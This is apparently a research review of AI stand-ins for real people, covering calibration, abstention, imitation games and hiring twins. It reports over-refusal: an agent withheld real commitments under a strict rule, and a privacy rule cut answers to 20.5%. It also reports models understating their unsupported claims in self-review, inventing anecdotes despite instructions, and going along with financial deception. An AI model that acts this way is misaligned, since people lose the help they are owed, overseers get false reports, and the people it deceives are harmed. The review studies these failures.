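If a stand-in could report how sure it was, a reader would know which answers to distrust. For 200 participants, Park and colleagues had the model give a probability for every answer option instead of choosing one. They scored these with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probabilities and what happened:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

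The outcome is 1 for the option the person chose and 0 for the others. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the person says yes, the squared difference is 0.09. At 0.5, it would be 0.25. Lower scores are better, so the researchers also calculated a skill score, which compares the stand-in with a forecast that gives everyone the percentages from the whole sample:

skill = 1 − (stand-in's Brier score / Brier score of the sample percentages)

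| | Demographic facts | Interview | Interview and survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration (lower is better) | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0014 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.062 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| Skill (higher is better) | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often those answers were right. A value of 0.0004 means a gap of about two percentage points, so when the interview stand-ins gave an answer a 70% chance, it was the person's answer about 70% of the time. Resolution measures how well the probabilities separate answers that people gave from answers they didn't. The sample percentages alone have a resolution of about 0.057.

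The stand-ins built from demographic facts had the best calibration but almost no skill. If 60% of people favour something, a model that gives every person a 60% chance of favouring it is perfectly calibrated, even with no information about any individual. Good calibration therefore shows only that a stand-in's stated confidence is accurate on average. The higher resolution of the stand-ins built from interviews shows that the interview helps distinguish one person from another.

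These results are encouraging for anyone who wants a stand-in to decline questions it is unsure about. Suppose a well-calibrated stand-in is 90% sure of its answer on half the questions and 50% sure on the other half. If it answers everything, it will be right 70% of the time. If it declines whenever it is less than 80% sure, it will answer half as many questions and be right on 90% of them.

But the probabilities are averages over all the survey questions, so they don't show whether calibration holds on subjects the interview never touched. The survey is also famous, and its published results may have been in the model's training data. The model would have no such results to draw on for a question about a new product. A probability also doesn't show where the confidence comes from. The model might give an answer a 90% probability because the nurse said so, or because nine in ten people like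 her would say so. The software needs the source as well as the probability to label an answer as known or guessed.

Putting the same question to the same model with an empty record is a better way to check whether a stand-in's answer comes from the interview than asking the stand-in twice. Park and colleagues' interview stand-ins repeated their answer 96% of the time but matched the person only 69% of the time. Where they differed from the generic answer, the one given with an empty record, they matched the person 62% of the time, while the generic answer matched in at most a quarter of those cases. An answer that stays the same when the record is empty may not come from the interview, although the person may simply hold the usual view.

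Sun and colleagues also had each model review its own responses and classify the claims in them, with mixed results. Qwen3-8B labelled 13% of its claims as unsupported, while the independent judge labelled 49%. Kimi-K2.5 labelled 58%, against the judge's 43%. Across the 12 models, those that reported fewer unsupported claims tended to make more, though with so few models the correlation (−0.60) could be chance. The reviews were more useful for comparing responses from the same model. Given one of a model's better responses and one of its worse ones, the self-review identified the worse one 58% to 83% of the time.

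When the researchers asked the same models directly what they could infer from the three facts and on what evidence, the judge found errors in only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences. The models thus seem to have at least some of the information needed to recognise a guess, but it has little effect when they write a description. It may therefore help to ask for the evidence first and then for the answer in the person's voice. The software would still have to check that evidence, since a model can cite genuine passages that have little to do with its answer.

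### The cost of declining

A rule that makes a stand-in decline to answer can also block answers it should give. Sadki's agent had a strict rule against stating unverified claims as facts. In one test, it mentioned no overdue commitments because every row in its list of commitments was still flagged as unchecked. Sadki had first put this down to poor judgement. After Sadki checked the rows, the same agent raised a real commitment without being asked. Its score for holding people to their promises rose from 0.53 to 0.67, though this was a single test on a scorecard Sadki designed.

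*Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) measured a similar effect in a test of privacy. An agent in a virtual world had access to several people's profiles and had to answer questions about things those people had already said aloud. Under its normal instructions, it answered 75% of the questions. When the researchers told it that profiles were confidential and that it should say it didn't know when asked about anything unsaid, it answered 20.5%. Under a milder rule, to use only what people had said aloud, it answered 61.5%.

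Instructions can also fail in the other direction, as when GPT-5.4 wrote Renze unsupported anecdotes despite having orders to admit what it didn't know. A test of declining therefore needs two scores:

correct refusals = unanswerable questions declined / all unanswerable questions

coverage = answerable questions answered / all answerable questions

A stand-in that always declines scores 100% on correct refusals and 0% on coverage, and one that never declines gets the reverse. *MOA* (2025), a method for training models to play characters, gives a score of zero to a model that answers a question outside the character's knowledge or refuses one within it.

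Some systems are already built to abstain. *PersonaCite* (Truss, 2026) describes interviewable characters that search real customer comments at every turn, name the source of each response, and decline to answer when they find no evidence. But these characters represent customers in general, and the study collected the opinions of 14 industry experts without measuring how often the system declined correctly. *REMORA* treats correct refusals as something to measure alongside correct answers. No published test yet seems to report both scores for stand-ins of real people.

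Such a test would also need a rule for deciding which questions count as answerable. If the nurse said she hates to see animals in cages, a question about zoos can be answered only by inference. For opinions, it may be better to let the stand-in answer and require it to state the inference, so the reader can judge it.

### False memories in the person interviewed

The interview itself can introduce a false memory. Renze cites a 2024 experiment by Chan and colleagues, in which a conversational AI amplified false memories in people it interviewed as witnesses. Interviews about someone's life differ from witness interviews, so the size of the risk for stand-ins is unknown.

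Suppose an AI interviewer asks, "How did your family cope when your father lost his job?" The person had said only that their father was afraid of losing it. If they go along with the question, the transcript will accurately record what they said, and the stand-in will repeat the story with a real passage to support it. If they later come to remember it that way, they will confirm the story when they review the record and may give the same account two weeks later, so retest agreement won't expose the error. Only an outside source, such as a relative or an old payslip, could.

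Researchers can check the wording of scripted questions beforehand, but a model writes its follow-up questions during the interview. Telling the model to ask only open questions about things the person has already mentioned, such as "What happened with your father's job after that?", would give it fewer chances to suggest details the person hasn't given.

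## Stand-ins that converse and speak for their owners

Some companies now sell stand-ins that talk to recruiters or colleagues on behalf of their owner, the source person. Researchers can compare a stand-in's answers with the person's own, but these listeners usually can't. They may judge a reply partly by whether it sounds like the owner. Three studies of imitation suggest that sounding like the owner is a poor guide to whether the owner holds the opinion.

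### The Personal Imitation Game

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed testing whether a judge could tell a machine from a human in a written conversation. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could distinguish a friend from a machine imitating that friend. In their Personal Imitation Game, a judge chats for up to ten minutes with two players who use aliases. One is the target, whom the judge knows, and the other pretends to be the target. The judge then picks the real one.

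The researchers first ran the game with people only, in ten groups of three students who knew each other. The judges were right in 17 of 30 rounds, which is close to guessing. Friends evidently find the game hard even without a machine, so fooling them is a fairly easy test to pass.

Afterwards, most groups said they had relied on word choice, habits such as typos and emojis, and signs of diligence or sociability. They rarely mentioned values or preferences, perhaps partly because of the topics. Players had to plan how to get a baby elephant off a skyscraper, stop a runaway train or defuse a bomb in a museum, and they were not allowed to ask unrelated personal questions.

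The researchers then built a stand-in for the study's lead author. They started with 434,085 messages from his conversations on six platforms between 2013 and 2024, including family chats and dating apps. He also took a 120-question personality test, described his writing habits and wrote a 2,400-word autobiography. Before each reply, the software searched the messages for the 50 most relevant passages and put them in the prompt with everything else. It used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in 2024, without extra training. The researchers slowed its replies to human typing speed.

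The judges were 20 of the author's male friends, who had known him for two to 13 years and didn't know that an AI was taking part. In one round, the stand-in took the author's place while a friend tried to impersonate him, and the judges chose the stand-in 7 times in 10 games. In a later round, the stand-in played against the author himself, and the judges chose it 7 times in 20 games.

A perfect imitation would win about half of its games against the real person. With so few games, neither result differs reliably from half, and the second is compatible with a true rate from 18% to 57%. The author also had to answer two chats at once in that round, which may have made him seem less like himself. When the researchers asked afterwards, six of the 20 friends said they had suspected an AI.

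The stand-in gave itself away mainly by exaggerating. It overused emojis, opened three messages with "Yo bruh" in the same format, and said "let's gooooo" early in a conversation, when the author usually saves it for the end. It also repeated points, summed up what everyone had said and avoided direct questions. When the author mentioned New Orleans, where he and the judge had been for a bachelor party, the stand-in received the message but missed the reference.

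Another friend called the stand-in incompetent and got no reaction, although the author "would've pushed back". This failure matters most for opinions, because a stand-in that uses someone's slang but never disagrees will misrepresent them in an argument. Wellyanto and colleagues suggest that their prompt's instruction to stay on topic may have discouraged disagreement.

### Writing style and opinions

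In an earlier study, *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), 114 people had three-minute chats with someone they knew or with a model imitating that person. The models imitated 12 people in all. Some were given a sample chat and a memory of the person's life. Others were versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, fine-tuned (trained further) on the person's real messages. Judges rated each chat from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human).

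| Who was writing | Judged to be the person | Rating, general topics | Rating, personal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with memory | 5.4% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| o1 with memory | 12.5% | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with memory | 25.0% | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 42.1% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Fine-tuned Llama with memory | 44.4% | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| The person | 70.5% | 4.4 | 5.1 |

Fine-tuning made the biggest difference. The larger models sounded too polished and enthusiastic, while a small model trained on the person's messages picked up their tone. Memory seemed to help on personal topics, such as a favourite holiday, and to hurt slightly on general ones, but both differences could be due to chance.

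Judges had to say whether they were talking to their friend, so a model could pass without giving the friend's opinions. One of the general topics was whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but judges did not have to say whether their friend likes it. The fine-tuned models sometimes switched opinions abruptly mid-conversation, yet they passed more often than the others. Asking about current events or where the person was at that moment exposed the models much more reliably than asking whether they were AI.

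*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared style and opinions more directly, using about ten years of one volunteer's private messages. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, imitated the volunteer in five ways: with fine-tuning alone, with each of two systems for searching the old messages, and with fine-tuning plus each system. Seven friends ranked the five imitations and the volunteer's real reply by how likely the volunteer was to have written each. Half of the 60 questions were everyday chat, and half concerned opinions and preferences.

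The friends ranked the real reply first most often, followed by the versions that combined fine-tuning with memory, then fine-tuning alone, then memory alone. Fine-tuning helped more with everyday chat, and memory with opinions and preferences. This makes sense, because training on messages mainly teaches a model how someone writes, while a memory search can find what they said about a subject.

Five strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, ranked one of the memory-based imitations above the volunteer's real replies. A recruiter meeting a candidate's stand-in has similarly limited knowledge of the candidate.

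Even a person's friends can prefer a reply for its style over one that matches the person's opinion. Asked to choose between big cities and small ones, the volunteer picked big cities. One of the versions with only memory also leaned towards big cities, while the version with only fine-tuning said that it was a tough one, that both had their appeal, and "What about you?" The friends gave the evasive reply the better average rank, 3.33 against 3.67. This is a single example with a small difference, but it illustrates a limit of the whole test, in which the friends ranked how plausible each reply was and nobody counted how often an imitation gave the volunteer's actual opinion.

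He and Yu (2026), in *The Situated Identity Test*, give a general reason why sounding in character isn't enough. They imagine two women named Mara, both 30-year-old software engineers from Montana with the same hobbies and personality. Only one of them has lived in Kyoto. A model that has only their shared profile must treat both women alike, so on any question where their correct answers differ:

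chance of being right about the first + chance of being right about the second ≤ 1

If two friends text in the same style but disagree about immigration, a model that knows only their style can't be reliably right about both. Its average accuracy across the two can't exceed 50% on questions where they disagree. He and Yu apply this argument to life histories, but it holds for opinions too.

### Trusting a familiar voice

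Recognising a friend's style in a message they sent is a good reason to think the opinion is theirs, because the same person chose both. A stand-in can take its style from old messages while its opinion is a guess, and someone who recognises the style may trust the opinion out of habit. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that people normally assume others are who they claim to be, so an imitation should pass more easily in everyday life than in a game where judges are looking for a fake.

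Owners may be misled too, because a draft that uses their favourite phrases is easy to approve without much thought, especially on a subject they have never considered.

All this is still an inference, because the three studies measured whether judges could identify the writer, not whether they believed the opinions or whether those opinions were correct. Researchers could measure the effect by having a stand-in express the same opinions, ones the person does not hold, in both a neutral summary and the person's own style. If the person's friends were more confident that the person held those opinions after reading the second version, the style would be misleading them.

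### The AI twin at a first interview

Ashutosh Garg, who heads the hiring-software company Eightfold AI, recently launched TwinCafe, a service that makes stand-ins for job seekers. As Stoller (2026) reports in *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin*, candidates upload their résumé, LinkedIn profile, work samples and other relevant documents, and get a link to share with employers. A recruiter can then question the stand-in about past jobs, skills or gaps in the candidate's work history before meeting the candidate. Some companies were already testing candidates' stand-ins in early recruitment by April 2026, according to Michaelides (2026), in *Do You Need A Digital Twin To Get Hired?*

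Garg argues that the service would improve access and save time. A stand-in could explain a career break or a change of industry that would otherwise count against an applicant. Recruiters could check facts beforehand and save the real interview for questions that need human judgement. They could also send their own AI agents to question the stand-ins, which would let them screen every applicant instead of five. Applicants would know that every recruiter had heard the same account.

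Garg also co-founded Viven, which makes stand-ins for employees. They answer colleagues' questions when the employee is ill or on holiday, and Viven says they can also make decisions for them (SiliconANGLE, 2025). This could save hours for a colleague who needs to find a file or check what a team agreed last week.

The case is strongest for facts already in the documents, but two of the uses Garg describes go beyond them. A résumé seldom gives the reason for a career break, so unless the candidate has uploaded an explanation, the stand-in has to decline to answer or risk making up a reason. A stand-in built from a résumé also can't verify the résumé, because it will repeat any false claim it contains.

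Recruiters may also ask whether the candidate would move to another city or how they would handle a difficult manager. These questions resemble the dilemmas on which Su and colleagues' stand-ins did no better than always giving the most common answer. That result is a strong reason not to let a stand-in decide for its owner. A wrong reply could end an application without the candidate ever hearing about it. Consistency then becomes a drawback, because a stand-in may give every recruiter the same wrong answer, whereas a person can do better after a bad interview.

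Stoller's article describes no limits on what the stand-in may say and no way for candidates to review and correct its answers. Candidates choose the documents, but that doesn't give them control over what the model infers.

Other vendors say more about control. Prifina's *About AI Twins* says owners can choose who sees private material and can update or remove it at any time. Matchwell's *AI & Voice Data Consent* says owners can review and override their stand-in's communications and correct its profile, and that they are responsible for the accuracy of the information they supply at the start. These are the companies' own descriptions, and they don't show how well the controls work.

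The European Union's AI Act will treat AI hiring tools as high-risk from December 2027, according to *Humanly acquires CareerArc, adding recruitment marketing to its AI hiring tools* (Stan, 2026). This may add requirements for agents that recruiters use to screen candidates, but it is less clear whether the classification covers a stand-in that a candidate sends.

### Approval, disclosure and checking back

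An owner can approve either what a stand-in says or what it knows. In the IMPersona experiments, the people being imitated controlled the models' outputs. This gives strong protection, but an owner who has to read every reply saves little time. Approving the stand-in's memory in advance takes less effort, but a model can still draw a false conclusion from approved facts. The prototype in *AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) leaves parts of a person's profile blank when there is little evidence for them, so the owner should have fewer guesses to catch.

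The owner's approval doesn't cover the other people in the record. Wellyanto and colleagues built their stand-in from messages involving 2,949 other people, who had not explicitly agreed to this use. The researchers removed names and sensitive conversations, and destroyed the processed messages when the study ended. For wider use, they want messaging platforms to notify the other people in a conversation and respect a refusal.

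Wellyanto and colleagues also argue that stand-ins should generally disclose that they are AI, and Matchwell promises this in its terms. Disclosure won't stop fraud, however. Shi and colleagues' fine-tuning cost less than $5 in computing, and all the models they tested eventually went along with financial deception, such as inventing an emergency to ask for money. For unauthorised stand-ins, Wellyanto and colleagues suggest a takedown procedure like the one for copyright.

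Disclosing that a stand-in is an AI solves only part of the problem, because a recruiter who knows this may still take "I'd be happy to relocate" as the candidate's own view. It would help if the stand-in distinguished the four kinds of response in He and Yu's test. It could answer a question about a job on the résumé, reject one that wrongly assumes the candidate has managed a team, abstain on relocation if the candidate has never discussed it, and withhold the candidate's current salary.

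Wellyanto and colleagues propose that a stand-in act alone only when the stakes are low, and get its owner's explicit approval before making a financial commitment or a legally binding decision. They want separate software to enforce this, because users can get a model to ignore its instructions. Lin and colleagues' prototype can request extra verification when it detects signs of manipulation or fraud.

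These rules are mainly about actions and scams, but an opinion can be costly without committing anyone to anything. "I wouldn't want to manage people" has no legal force, yet it could lose someone a job. A broader rule would compare the expected cost of a mistake with the cost of asking:

check back if chance of being wrong × cost of a wrong answer > cost of asking

A stand-in should call its owner when the expected time lost to a wrong answer exceeds the time the call takes. Suppose it is 70% sure that its owner would relocate, and a wrong answer would mean another 40 hours of job hunting. The expected loss is 0.3 × 40, or 12 hours, so a five-minute call is worthwhile. If it is equally sure which software the owner uses, and a mistake takes two minutes to correct, the expected loss is 36 seconds, so it should just answer. This rule works only if the stand-in's confidence matches how often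 it is right, which was true on the Stanford survey but may not be true for a recruiter's questions.

Limiting the stand-in's job would make all of this easier. Brunet proposes a "delegate", a partial clone that handles one task for a limited time and leaves a short record when it finishes. A job candidate could send one to a single employer and have it expire after the screening. The candidate could then read its record before the real interview, in case the recruiter brings up something it said.
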